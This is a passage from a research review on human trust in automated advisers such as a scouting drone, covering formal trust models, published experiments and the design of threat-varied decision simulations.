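| Minimum | Rises from 0.50 to 0.80 | Stays at 0.20 |
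| Product | Rises from 0.32 to 0.58 | Rises from 0.08 to 0.14 |

If people average the three components, then with any set of weights, better reliability adds the same amount of trust whatever they think of the drone's intent. If they multiply the components, it adds much less when they think the intent is poor. If they go by the weakest component, it adds nothing when that component is intent.

The sliders can make ratings formed by averaging the components look as if they were formed by multiplying them, because a soldier who has already set his trust near the bottom cannot lower it much further. Multiplication also needs a true zero, which most questionnaires lack. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rating of 4 is twice a rating of 2, but if the same scale is numbered from 0 to 6, those ratings become 3 and 1, and the first is three times the second. Asking for probabilities avoids this problem.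 The minimum rule is the easiest to refute, because any consistent rise in trust when reliability improves and intent stays poor counts against it.

Existing evidence does not show which of the rules is correct. Balis and O'Neill claim that trust points multiply, but they give no measurements to support this. Standard regressions, including many of those behind the correlations in Razin and Feigh's review, add up weighted components. This builds in a rule close to averaging, so the regressions cannot test that rule. Smith and colleagues' pilot, which varied explanation and agreement together, had roughly the right design for comparing the rules but was too imprecise to decide among them.

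The right rule for combining the components may also depend on which of the drone's outputs the soldier is using. The drone's recommendation suits him only if its estimate is sound and its priorities match his, so a rule close to the product of reliability and intent makes sense. He can judge the displayed threat level by reliability alone, provided the drone's priorities do not affect the number.

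Understanding is the hardest component to fit into any of these formulas. Airline passengers trust aircraft they cannot explain, which suggests that a low score for understanding does not cancel out high scores for the other components. Razin and Feigh treat understanding as something that comes before the other beliefs and shapes them. On that view, learning that the drone senses only heat should lower the soldier's estimate of its reliability behind metal walls, and multiplying by a separate score for understanding would count the same information twice.

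## Formal models of trust and choice

Nobody has established which rule people use to combine their beliefs about a machine, but we can work out what they should do given any set of beliefs. A formal model represents the beliefs as numbers, derives a choice from them, and specifies how each outcome changes them. The simplest case is one soldier at one door whose only belief is about how accurate the drone is.

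### The reliance threshold

Suppose half of the buildings in a district contain a threat, and the soldier believes that the drone is right with probability *a*, whether or not a building contains one. When the drone reports "safe", the chance of a threat is 1 − *a*. By the cost rule, he should go in without the armoured robot only if that chance is no higher than his cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.30, *a* must be at least 0.70, so his reliance threshold is 0.70.

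If a gunman would do three times as much harm, the loss rises from the equivalent of 50 seconds to 150, while the robot still takes 15. The cut-off falls to 0.10 and the reliance threshold rises to 0.90. A soldier who rightly believes that the drone is 80% accurate should therefore follow its "safe" reports when the loss is 50 seconds but not when it is 150.

For any base rate *b*, loss *L* and cost of protection *C*, he should follow a "safe" report when

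*a* / (1 − *a*) ≥ [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(*L* − *C*) / *C*].

The left side is the odds that the drone is right. The first bracket on the right is the odds of a threat before any report. The second compares the losses from his two possible mistakes: *L* − *C* if he goes in unprotected and meets a gunman, and *C* if he waits for the robot and finds nobody.

| Base rate | Accuracy needed to follow "safe" | Accuracy needed if harm triples |
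|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 57.5% (the Michigan task) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Thresholds below 0.50 mean that a coin toss would be good enough, because he should go in unprotected even without a report.

As threats become more harmful, a soldier needs more trust in a drone to follow advice that would expose him to them, but less to follow its warnings. If the drone reports "danger" in a district with a 50% base rate, the chance of a threat equals the drone's accuracy, *a*. He should therefore call up the robot if *a* is at least 0.30, or at least 0.10 if the harm triples. A soldier who faces deadly gunmen can sensibly obey a mediocre drone's warnings and ignore its reassurances. Recording only how often he followed its advice would show moderate reliance and hide this difference.

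In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman made a similar comparison in words, proposing that people take a risk on another party when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. They did not specify how to compare trust with risk, which have no common unit. Both sides of the inequality above are odds, at least for trust in reliability. The trust on the left also stays the same when the stakes on the right change, as it should if trust is an attitude.

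### Self-confidence

The soldier may also have his own opinion of the building. In 1994, Lee and Moray added self-confidence to the study of trust in automation. They found that operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability, and manual control when they trusted themselves more.

*Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass) describes how Gao and Lee turned this idea into a simulation. A person's trust changes with the machine's perceived performance, and their self-confidence changes with their own. The gap between trust and self-confidence determines whether the person relies on the machine, which determines whose performance counts in the next step. If operators see how well the machine works only while they are using it, an early failure can push their trust below their self-confidence. They then work by hand,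 and may keep doing so because they never see the machine succeed.

The gap is a reasonable guide when one party must take control, but the soldier can use both judgements. In that situation, a person can trust a machine more than their own judgement and still be right to overrule it. Suppose the drone is right 80% of the time, the soldier's own impression of a building is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The drone reports "safe", but the building looks dangerous to him. Under the gap rule he should go in, because he trusts the drone more than himself. But with a base rate of 50%, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a threat at 37%, which is above his cut-off of 30%, so he should wait for the robot. If his impressions were right only 60% of the time, the chance would be 27% and he should go in.

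### How experience changes trust

The soldier has to learn the drone's accuracy from what he sees. Guo and Yang proposed a simple rule for this in 2021, based on the Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters act as running totals of good experiences (α) and bad ones (β). Average trust is α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed weight to α and each failure adds a different fixed weight to β, so a failure can count for more than a success.

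Suppose a soldier starts with counts of 8 and 2, and that a success counts as 1 and a failure as 3.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Four successes | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Eight more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

He needs four successes to bring his trust back above 0.70 and twelve to regain all he lost. A second failure would then lower his trust less than the first did, to only 0.71.

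The weights also determine where trust settles. If failures count triple, trust in a drone that is right 90% of the time approaches 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. For a drone that is right 80% of the time, it approaches 0.57. If the soldier treats 0.57 as the drone's accuracy, he will refuse all its "safe" reports because that figure is below the threshold of 0.70, even though the true accuracy of 0.80 is above it. He will continue to undertrust the drone however long he works with it.

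The rule does not discount old outcomes, which is unrealistic when a machine changes. A soldier who started with counts of 8 and 2 and then saw 90 successes would have a trust of 0.98. If the drone then broke, his trust would fall to 0.50 only after 32 failures in a row. A modeller can fix this by reducing both counts before each update. With a 10% reduction each time, three failures are enough.

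### Differences between people

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) tested the Beta rule on 45 people in a 100-house version of the Michigan task. The software set each person's starting counts and weights from their first 20 trust ratings, then adjusted them after every five houses. The rule's predictions were typically off by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bhat and colleagues did not compare this with a simpler forecast, such as assuming that each rating would equal the one before, so it is hard to say how much the rule adds.

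They then sorted people by how high their trust was and how badly the rule predicted it. "Bayesian decision makers" were predictable and generally trusting, while "disbelievers" were predictable and distrustful. The trust of "oscillators" swung quickly and was hard to predict. Disbelievers had expected less of automation than the other two groups, and oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. The study compared many traits among 45 people, so these differences are only suggestive. Oscillators are also defined partly by how poorly the rule fit them, so a better rule might put some of them in another group.

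Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, grouped people by how their trust changed. Participants watched a simulated self-driving car pass through ten intersections and rated their trust after each. At some intersections, the car braked late and hard. The 138 people in the analysis fell into two groups. "Confident" people started with more trust than "skeptical" ones, lost it more slowly, and trusted the car more while recovering from a failure. Separate models for the two groups predicted trust better than a single model for everyone or models based on demographic factors.

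The number of types evidently depends on the task and on the features researchers use for sorting. A simulation can avoid choosing a number by drawing each simulated soldier's starting counts and weights from a continuous range.

Liu and colleagues' ratings also test the Beta rule. In the drives they describe, the first failure lowered trust more than a later one did, as the rule predicts. But trust grew more slowly after a failure than it had at the start. With the counts in the example above, the rule gives the opposite result, since a success adds 0.018 to trust before the failure and 0.027 after it. Other starting counts can reverse this, so the ratings do not refute the rule. Modellers should, however, fit the starting counts to data rather than choose them for convenience.

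### Agents that differ in capability and strategy

The Beta rule uses only a machine's successes and failures. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) set out to also include how the machine works. In their experiment, 80 people searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles alongside a software agent. The agents varied in capability, reporting 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles they had found, and in strategy, moving in orderly rows, at random, or straight to each target. For 42 people, the agent's capability changed from trial to trial and its strategy only every 21 trials. For the other 38, the reverse was true.

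Trust rose with capability. On a scale from each person's lowest rating to their highest, the first group's average trust was 0.18, 0.37 and 0.53 for the three capability levels. But capability explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings. Dekarske and colleagues then fitted a time-series model that also used the ratings and errors from previous trials. Lee and Moray built a similar model in 1992 for operators of a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant.

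| Typical prediction error | Capability changes every trial | Capability changes every 21 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Time series, fitted to the same group | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| Time series, fitted to the other group | 0.094 | 0.067 |

Dekarske and colleagues found that past trust improved a model's predictions for the group it was fitted to. When they applied each model to the other group, most of the improvement disappeared in one case and the predictions became worse in the other. A model fitted to one sequence of agents may therefore predict poorly for another. The same problem could affect a simulation that fits a model to one sequence of threats and then runs it on many.

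The final model represents trust in reliability. It omits the agent's strategy because Dekarske and colleagues could not separate the effect of strategy from that of capability. The experiment varied the two independently, so the difficulty may have come from how the researchers coded the categories. In an earlier analysis, Dekarske and Joshi had found that people gave higher trust ratings when the agent's strategy was easier to follow.

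### Inferring trust from behaviour

Asking people to rate their trust interrupts the task, so some modellers infer trust from what people do. Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), as Hussein and colleagues describe it, first predicts a person's trust from the previous estimate and the machine's recent performance. It then corrects the prediction using the person's behaviour. For example, if the machine has just made a mistake but the person does not intervene, their trust was probably higher than predicted. Occasional ratings can improve the estimate. Xu and Dudek trained a separate model for each person.

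OPTIMo estimates trust but does not determine what the machine should do about it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which the scouting robot used to reason about buildings, can do both. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, used one to reason about the person, with these parts:

- The hidden state is the person's trust and mental workload, each either low or high.
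- The inputs are the machine's current recommendation, whether its last one was right, and how much information it displays.
- Transition probabilities describe how the inputs change the hidden state.
- The observations are whether the person follows the advice and how long they take to decide.
- The reward is the time lost through each choice and through the delay before it, counted as a penalty.

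After each choice, the software uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the hidden state. It then selects the display that should give the best reward over the coming trials. It cannot change the recommendation itself.

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people, who each searched 15 buildings in three online missions. Half of the buildings held gunmen. Searching in heavy armour took 7 seconds and was always safe. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus another 20 seconds if the participant met a gunman. A robot recommended light or heavy armour and was right 70% of the time, but participants did not know how accurate it was. At low transparency, the robot gave only its finding and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected, and high transparency added seven thermal images of the interior.

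In the fitted model, people had an 87% chance of starting with high trust. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the chance that trust would rise to high or stay there was above 91%. The chance was lower when it recommended light armour. High transparency was usually most likely to turn high trust into low, because the images helped people see when the robot was wrong.

Akash and colleagues then let the software choose the display in two experiments, with 100 and 97 people in the analysis. They tried three policies that weighted good choices against quick ones differently. The policy that gave a second of deliberation the same weight as a second lost to a bad choice never showed the thermal images. This is because a person who always wore heavy armour would spend 7 seconds on each building, while one with perfect knowledge would average 5. The images could save the person in armour at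 most 2 seconds per building, but the average time to decide was about 3.0 seconds under high workload and 0.7 under low.

With all three policies, people made better choices than with fixed low transparency and decided faster than with fixed high transparency. Their choices were no better than with high transparency, and they decided no faster than with low transparency. A designer could probably get similar compromises by showing the images at randomly chosen buildings. Akash and colleagues did not test this, so their experiments don't show whether estimating each person's trust caused the improvements.

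It is also doubtful that the hidden state is trust, because it does little more than record the person's latest choice. In the fitted model, people with high trust followed the advice 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust refused it 99.7% of the time. If the software put the chance of high trust at 87%, a single refusal would cut it to 13%.

This is a problem because a person can refuse advice without thinking any less of the machine. Heavy armour adds 4 seconds but saves 20 if there is a gunman, so it is worth wearing when the chance of a gunman is above 0.20. When a robot with 70% accuracy recommends light armour, that chance is still 0.30. Participants who knew the robot's accuracy and saw only its recommendation should therefore have worn heavy armour every time. In the model, their trust would have switched between high and low whenever the recommendation changed, even though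 their belief about the robot stayed the same.

The results do support the reliance threshold as a rough description of behaviour. The accuracy needed to follow the robot's advice was 0.80 for light armour and 0.20 for heavy armour, and people were readier to follow the advice with heavy armour.

### Replacing one number with three

To represent reliability, understanding and intent separately, a modeller can give the simulated soldier three beliefs about the advice to go in without the armoured robot:

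- *h* is the drone's accuracy when its sensor works.
- *u* is the chance that the sensor works in this building, given what he understands about it. If it does not work, its reading is no better than a coin toss.
- *i* is the chance, once he has heard the advice, that it takes danger into account as he would. Otherwise the program is just keeping to its timetable, whatever is inside.

With a base rate of 0.5, the chance of a threat after the advice to go in is

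P(threat) = 0.5 − *i* × *u* × (*h* − 0.5).

Many combinations of beliefs give the same result. The three soldiers in the table all estimate the chance of a threat at 0.34, just above their cut-off of 0.30, so they all refuse.

| Source of doubt | *h* | *u* | *i* | This building | Same advice, building where the sensor surely works | This building, if the display also shows that the sensor found nobody |
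|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.66 | 1 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Understanding | 0.90 | 0.4 | 1 | Refuses | Goes in | Refuses |
| Intent | 0.90 | 1 | 0.4 | Refuses | Refuses | Goes in |

An experimenter can infer only the product *i* × *u* × (*h* − 0.5) from accept-or-reject data, so collecting more data of the same kind would not separate the beliefs. Soldiers who estimate the same threat will refuse equally often, even if people sometimes choose at random. To separate the beliefs, the experimenter has to change the situation in a way that affects only one of them, as in the last two columns, or ask the soldier directly.

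Each belief also needs its own rule for learning. The Beta counts can track *h*. Bayes' rule can update *u* when the soldier learns something about how the sensor works. He can update *i* by comparing the recommendations with the threat levels on the display.

A bad outcome affects *h*, *u* and *i*. Suppose a soldier starts with *h* = 0.9 and with *u* and *i* both at 0.8, which puts the chance of a threat at 0.244. He goes in and meets a gunman. Given that outcome, there is a 41% chance that the program was keeping to its timetable, a 33% chance that it relied on a sensor that did not work there, and a 26% chance that a working sensor made an ordinary error. By Bayes' rule, both *u* and *i* should fall from 0.80 to 0.59. Because the chance of an ordinary error is 26%, he should add only about a quarter of a failure to his count for the sensor's accuracy.

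One gunshot therefore lowers several beliefs at once, even in someone who reasons perfectly. Such reasoning, as well as the halo effect, may cause some of the correlation between trust components in questionnaires.

### Simulated people and what "validated" means

Any of these models can make choices in place of a person, but the results are worth little unless someone has checked the model against real people. Hussein and colleagues report that modellers have validated most trust models by showing that the models reproduce data from human experiments. A model can pass this test and still wrongly predict the effect of a design change.

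Hussein and colleagues describe a study by Clare, who modelled operators supervising several unmanned vehicles. In his model, operators with less initial trust intervened more often and performed better. To test this, he gave people favourable or unfavourable information about the system to raise or lower their initial trust. Overall performance did not differ between the groups, and people with lowered trust made more errors. Only frequent video gamers did better with lowered trust, perhaps because they had spare mental capacity for the extra interventions.

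*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) presents an agent-based model, in which each simulated person or robot follows its own rules and the modeller observes what happens when they interact. Each simulated person has a trust score from 0 to 100, which changes as robots succeed, fail and send messages. Kalluri calls the framework "empirically-validated". To validate it, he varied eight factors, such as reliability and transparency, measured how strongly each correlated with trust, and compared the results with a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. Four of the eight correlations fell within the published confidence intervals, and the factors ranked in roughly the same order of importance as in the meta-analysis.

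This is weak support because Kalluri had already used the same meta-analysis to set how fast trust rises and falls, and he collected no new data from people. The size of a simulated correlation also depends on how widely the modeller varies a factor and how much random noise the program adds.

The framework also failed a test of how failures affect trust. Kalluri's benchmark, taken from the meta-analysis, was that people lose 1.50 times as much trust through failures as they gain through successes, and he programmed failures to count 1.5 times as much as successes. But over whole runs, the total trust lost averaged only 0.31 of the total gained. He suggests this is because failures are rarer than successes when robots are reliable, and trust can recover between failures. This cannot be the full explanation, because the ratio was still only 0.37 when robots were 50% reliable. At that reliability,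 losses would have been at least as large as gains if outcomes alone had changed trust. Much of the gain probably came from other sources, such as the robots' messages.

The least reliable robots in Kalluri's results ended up with the most trust, mainly because he set their team's initial trust high. Trust in these robots, which were 40% reliable, rose from 70 to 73 out of 100, while trust in the most reliable robots, which were 90% reliable, rose from 20 to 38. It is still odd that trust in the least reliable robots rose at all when only a third of tasks were completed successfully, and a user should find out why before relying on the framework to detect overtrust.

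A human digital twin is a computer model that imitates how a person, or a type of person, would respond. In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) built twins from five language models and had them chat as members of a team on a mission. They compared the conversations with the log of a real team's successful mission. The twins were too positive, even when their instructions included the real log. With most of the models, they also used more subjective language than the real team. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the real team when it was given the log. With Llama 3.1, some twins tried to write the whole simulation in a single reply.

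The comparison covered how the twins talked and did not test whether they trusted as people do. Nguyen and colleagues planned a separate study in which twins with different personalities would work with AI agents of varying competence and transparency, and they expected the results to match those of human experiments. But a match would be weak evidence if the language models had learned those findings from their training data. Comparing the twins with a human experiment that was still unpublished when the models were trained would be a better test. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones might behave differently.

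Language models can also answer questionnaires as ordinary participants, without imitating anyone in particular. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that twins may answer repeated questions more consistently than people do. This could be a problem because people's inconsistency affects their decisions. Suppose soldiers who believe the threat is just below their cut-off still refuse to enter 40% of the time. If their simulated counterparts always enter, the simulation will miss those refusals.

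Twins may be least suited to studying intent. Nguyen and colleagues expect experiments on an AI agent's integrity to be less valid with twins, because breaches of integrity affect people partly through emotions, which twins do not have. If a twin keeps trusting an agent after it breaks a rule, that would be poor evidence that a soldier would too.

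## How to build a decision-point simulation with varied threats

Simulated soldiers are only useful if they behave like real people, so researchers have to observe real people making these choices. To do that safely, they simulate the buildings, the gunmen and the drone. The builder first chooses the decision and what participants can lose with each option, because these determine which threat levels are worth testing. The builder then varies the threat, alters the machine, chooses the measures, and decides how much participants will learn about the results of their choices.

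### The decision and its costs

People shouldn't be able to do the task well without the machine. Ficke and colleagues built a search mission in which only the drones could reach rooftops and only the ground vehicles could clear rubble from a doorway. Participants therefore had to use the machines, and used them often enough for trust to develop. In the building search, the soldier needs the drone because he can't see through walls.

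The Michigan task offered two options, with or without the armoured robot. A builder could add a way to check, such as a hand-held scanner that shows for certain whether a gunman is inside, but the time a check takes matters. Suppose it takes *K* seconds and the threat probability is *p*. A soldier who checks loses *K* + 15*p* seconds on average, since he calls up the robot only if he finds a gunman. Going in unprotected loses 50*p* seconds on average, and using the robot without checking loses 15. If a check takes 5 seconds, it is the best option whenever *p* is between 0.14 and 0.67, so a sensible participant would check a large share of the buildings. If it takes more than 10.5 seconds, it is never the best option.

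The Michigan experimenters let participants decide how to weigh health against time. This suits a study of people's priorities, but makes it hard to say which choices were mistakes. Experimenters can set the exchange rate themselves by tying payment to both. Suppose each participant starts with a $10 bonus and loses half a cent for every second and five cents for every point of health. Using the robot then costs 7.5 cents and meeting a gunman without it costs 25 cents, which gives a cut-off of 7.5/25, or 0.30.

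*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes an experiment that set people's attitude to risk in another way. The experimenters told some participants that they had a high chance of a large penalty, to make them cautious, and others that they had a low chance of a small one, to make them take risks. They then paired each person with a robot that assumed either the right or the wrong attitude. This way, the experimenters know the person's goal and whether the robot's goal matches it. But the two groups also hold different beliefs about the likelihood and severity of harm, so the method would not suit a study that varies the threat separately.

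### Threat variables

A builder can make a decision point more or less threatening in at least five ways.

| Variable | How to vary it | What it changes for the soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Put gunmen in more or fewer of the district's buildings | The chance of a threat before the drone reports |
| Severity | Make a gunman cost 15 points of health instead of 5 | The cut-off for using the robot, which falls from 0.30 to 0.10 |
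| Ambiguity | Make the street a better or worse guide to what is inside | How well he can judge for himself |
| Time pressure | Allow 5 seconds for the choice instead of 20 | How much of the display he can read and think about |
| Deception | Let an adversary hide gunmen from the drone's sensor | Whether the drone's past record still applies |

Designers can easily change two of these by accident. In the scouting-robot experiments, entering a dangerous building without protection meant searching the whole town again. A mistake at the eighth building wasted much more time than one at the first, so severity rose during each mission even though the experimenters did not intend to vary it.

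Time pressure can also change how much the soldier values each second. If a tight deadline doubles that value, the 15 seconds for the robot count as 30, and his cut-off rises from 0.30 to 0.60. He will then follow more of the machine's advice to go in, even if he trusts it no more than before. Shortening the time allowed for each choice without changing the mission clock avoids this problem.

Studying the effect of time pressure also requires a comparison without it. Robinette and Wagner (2015) found in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* that trust fell significantly after a robot failed once at guiding people. To learn how much the urgency contributed, an experimenter would have to stage the same failure for people in no hurry.

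Deception makes the machine's errors more harmful than you would expect from its average accuracy. Suppose half of the buildings contain gunmen and the drone is normally right 90% of the time, so 10% of the buildings it reports as safe are dangerous. That figure rises to 24% if an adversary can hide the gunmen at a fifth of the dangerous buildings, and to 31% if he can hide them at a third. At 31%, a soldier whose cut-off is a 30% risk should stop acting on "safe" reports.

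Deception can also affect trust in the machine's intent. Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues note in *Trust In Autonomous Systems For Threat Analysis* (2018) that an operator who sees a machine behave strangely may wonder whether an enemy has hacked it. An experimenter who wants to isolate the components of trust should therefore test deception in a separate study.

The displayed threat level may not match the true probability of a threat, depending on how the software generates it. In the simulation by Bhat and colleagues, the software first decided whether a site contained a threat, then drew the displayed level from a distribution that peaked at 0.9 for dangerous sites and at 0.1 for safe ones. If the distributions were Beta(5.5, 1.5) and its mirror image, for example, and half of the sites were dangerous, a site with a displayed level of 0.70 would contain a threat 97% of the time. Participants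 who took the display literally would seem badly calibrated because of a fault in the software. The builder can avoid this by drawing the threat level first and then placing a threat at the site with that probability.

### Changing one component at a time

Wang and colleagues built their scouting robot with a separate setting for each component of trust. They could adjust its ability by changing the accuracy of its sensors, its benevolence by changing the weights it gave to its teammate's health and to time, and its transparency by changing which parts of its calculation it disclosed. Their experiment varied only ability and explanation.

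Kalluri changed several settings at once in the scenarios for his simulated teams, so a difference in trust between two scenarios doesn't show which setting caused it. In the worst case, the robots were 40% reliable, 30% transparent and 90% autonomous. In the best case, they were 82% reliable and 75% transparent, and their operators were experienced.

To change reliability alone, the builder can keep the drone's reports the same and change what is inside the buildings. Suppose 10 of 20 buildings contain gunmen, and the drone reports danger at 10 buildings with one false alarm and one miss, so its accuracy is 90%. Moving the gunmen from two buildings it correctly marked as dangerous to two it correctly marked as safe lowers the accuracy to 70%. Participants still see the same reports and reasons, and the number of gunmen in the district stays the same.

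If the program adjusts its threat estimates for a worse sensor, more of them will fall between its own cut-off and the soldier's, as they did when dust degraded the scans. Lowering the machine's accuracy would then also expose its priorities, so the program should assume the same sensor accuracy in every version.

The builder can vary the machine's intent by changing its weights while keeping the sensor the same. The main risk is that participants will mistake a goal mismatch for an error, as when a soldier blames the sensor after a machine that prioritizes speed sends him into danger. They can also mistake an error for a goal mismatch. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) warns that trust may suffer when robots only appear to pursue priorities that conflict with the team's interest. Telling participants the weights before the mission reduces this confusion,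 and asking them afterwards to explain bad advice shows how much of it remains.

When a machine has information that a person lacks, its recommendations can also seem to reflect different priorities. In their experiments on machines that learn a person's priorities, Bhat and colleagues gave the recommending program prior knowledge about the sites that participants did not have, so that participants would need the program. Its recommendations may then differ from the choices of someone who weighs health and time exactly as the program does. A test of intent should give the participant and the machine the same information, or at least tell the participant that the machine has more.

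Another approach is to have errors and selfish acts lose the team the same number of points. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned game in which a person and a robot search separately for targets. In one condition, the robot sometimes picks red targets, which each lose the team 100 points. In the other, it sometimes picks pink targets, which lose the team the same amount but add 100 points to an individual score. In each round, the team loses the same amount in both conditions, so the size of the loss cannot explain a difference in trust. The plan covers the machine's objective but not its weights, and participants might still think the robot picked a pink target by mistake.

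Rezaei Khavas and colleagues had reason to expect a difference, because earlier research on how people judge each other found that they give more weight to good performances than bad ones when assessing competence, but more weight to bad acts than good ones when assessing integrity. Their paper gives no results. A later design, *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), adds a robot that picks only targets that help the team. Comparison with this baseline would show how much each kind of failure reduces trust, as well as which reduces it more.

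Understanding is the hardest component to change alone, because informative reasons often reveal something about reliability. For example, Wang and colleagues' software could produce a message saying that the robot's image processing misses armed gunmen 30% of the time. A soldier who reads it learns both that the robot relies on a camera and how often the camera fails. To change understanding alone, the experimenter can tell everyone the machine's accuracy and weights before the mission. During the mission, one group sees the reason for each recommendation and the other sees an irrelevant message of the same length, such as one about the building's age. Both groups then have the same amount to read and the same information about reliability and intent.

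### Measures and feedback

A choice is most informative about trust if the participant makes it before seeing the outcome. In Rezaei Khavas and colleagues' game, the participant must decide whether to add the robot's points to the team's score before seeing what the robot collected. In the Michigan task, the trust slider appeared only after the outcome, so each rating partly reflects the latest result. These ratings are better suited to predicting the next choice than to explaining the one just made.

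At each site, the software can record the participant's choice and how long it took. The participant can also estimate the chance of a gunman, which an experimenter can compare with the true probability. The Michigan experimenters waited until the end of each mission to give longer measures, including a nine-question trust scale and a workload scale.

Showing the outcome after every site lets people learn how good the machine is, but luck then affects their beliefs, and a single gunshot can lower their opinion of all three components. Without feedback, their beliefs are more stable, but they have no experience to calibrate their trust against. A reasonable compromise is to give feedback during training and withhold it during the test.

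### Trust in the danger zone

*Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) varied the visible danger and the robot's verdict in a task much like the building search. It used a method that Matthews and colleagues had developed with a video-game engine, in which a participant plays a soldier clearing a route through a town with a robot partner. Matthews and colleagues expected to learn the most from cases in which the robot's verdict conflicted with what the person could see.

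The participants, 118 psychology students, checked 24 urban scenes along a convoy's route. Three features set the level of danger. Low-danger scenes had new buildings and one suspicious object, and one person in three seemed angry. Medium-danger scenes had dirty, slightly run-down buildings, two suspicious objects, and one or two people making angry gestures. High-danger scenes had boarded or broken windows, more suspicious objects, fire or smoke, and people who seemed ready to fight.

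After about 20 seconds, a message gave the robot's verdict (safe or threat) and the reason for it. Half of the participants got physical reasons, such as heat readings, traces of chemicals or the outline of a weapon on an X-ray. The other half got psychological reasons, such as signs of stress in people's faces or voices. Participants then rated the threat, their own emotions, their confidence in the verdict and how likely they were to act on the robot's recommendation, but they never learned whether the robot had been right.

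The changes to the scenes worked as intended, raising the average threat rating on a five-point scale from 1.55 in low-danger scenes to 2.61 in medium and 3.54 in high. Anxiety rose too, from 1.59 to 2.63, but more anxious people did not trust the robot noticeably less.

Trust depended mainly on whether the robot's verdict fitted the scene. It averaged about 4 out of 5 when the robot reported safety in a low-danger scene or a threat in a high-danger one, and about 2.5 when the verdict and scene conflicted. The type of reason the robot gave made no significant difference to average trust. But when it gave psychological reasons, people who were already confident that security robots could judge human behaviour trusted it more (a correlation of 0.42), which was not the case when it gave physical reasons (−0.10). Since everyone received reasons, the experiment can't show whether giving them increases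 trust.

Lin and colleagues describe the ratings as broadly consistent with Bayesian reasoning, so the ratings may not measure trust in the robot as a whole. Suppose someone is 80% sure from looking at the street that there is a threat, and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. They should then think a "threat" verdict has a 94% chance of being right and a "safe" verdict only 50%. Their confidence differs between the two verdicts even though their belief about the robot's accuracy is the same. A simulation should therefore include questions about trust in the machine in general as well as in each verdict.

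The two trust ratings, confidence in the verdict and willingness to act on the advice, correlated at 0.94, so a later study could replace one of them with a real choice.

The design also has a deliberate confound, because the robot's verdict usually matched the scene.

| Danger in the scene | "Safe" verdicts | "Threat" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 7 |

Coded as 1, 2 and 3, the danger levels correlate with the verdicts at 0.61. Lin and colleagues accepted this correlation to keep the robot realistic. They felt that equal numbers of each verdict at every danger level would quickly undermine trust in the robot and make the results less general. With equal numbers, the verdicts would have conflicted with 8 of the 16 low- and high-danger scenes, rather than 2.

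Their reason is sound, but it leaves only one scene for each kind of conflict, which makes at least one effect hard to interpret. When the robot reported a threat in a low-danger scene of people standing near a bus stop, participants trusted it more if it gave physical reasons than if it gave psychological ones. One group read that an X-ray camera had detected a weapon, and the other read that someone's speech sounded agitated, though participants could not hear the speech. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may come from peculiarities of those messages.

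Rotating which scenes get the unusual verdict would stop the results depending on a single bus stop scene, without making the robot less realistic. Each of the eight high-danger scenes could have the unusual "safe" verdict for one participant in eight, and the low-danger scenes could rotate in the same way. Every participant would still see a robot whose verdicts usually fitted the scene.

### A 24-cell design for the building search

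A full design for the soldier's task can combine two levels of each trust component with three threat levels. In this version, the drone's sensor reads "clear", "danger" or "unclear". It reads "unclear" at a fifth of the buildings, regardless of whether a gunman is inside.

| Factor | Levels | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Clear and danger readings are right 90% or 75% of the time | Between people |
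| Understanding | The display adds the sensor's reading to the advice, or an irrelevant fact of the same length | Between people |
| Intent | The program values a point of health at 10 seconds, as the participant's bonus does, or at 4 | Between people |
| Threat level | Gunmen are in 35%, 50% or 65% of the buildings in a district | Within each person |

The three components give eight versions of the machine. Each participant works with only one, because people can't forget how a machine works once they have learned it, and those who have met a machine with bad priorities may suspect the next one too. Threat level can vary within each participant because moving to another district is a natural part of the mission. Every participant visits all three districts, and equal numbers do so in each of the six possible orders.

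The threat levels are all between the two programs' cut-offs, 0.30 and 0.75. When a reading is unclear, the best estimate of the threat is the base rate, so the program with the participant's weights recommends the armoured robot and the program that gives more weight to time recommends going in. With base rates of 20% and 80%, both programs would make the same recommendation even after an unclear reading, and the change of weights would have no effect. Both recommend going in after a "clear" reading and using the robot after a "danger" reading. They assume 90% sensor accuracy in every version, so a worse sensor does not change their recommendations.

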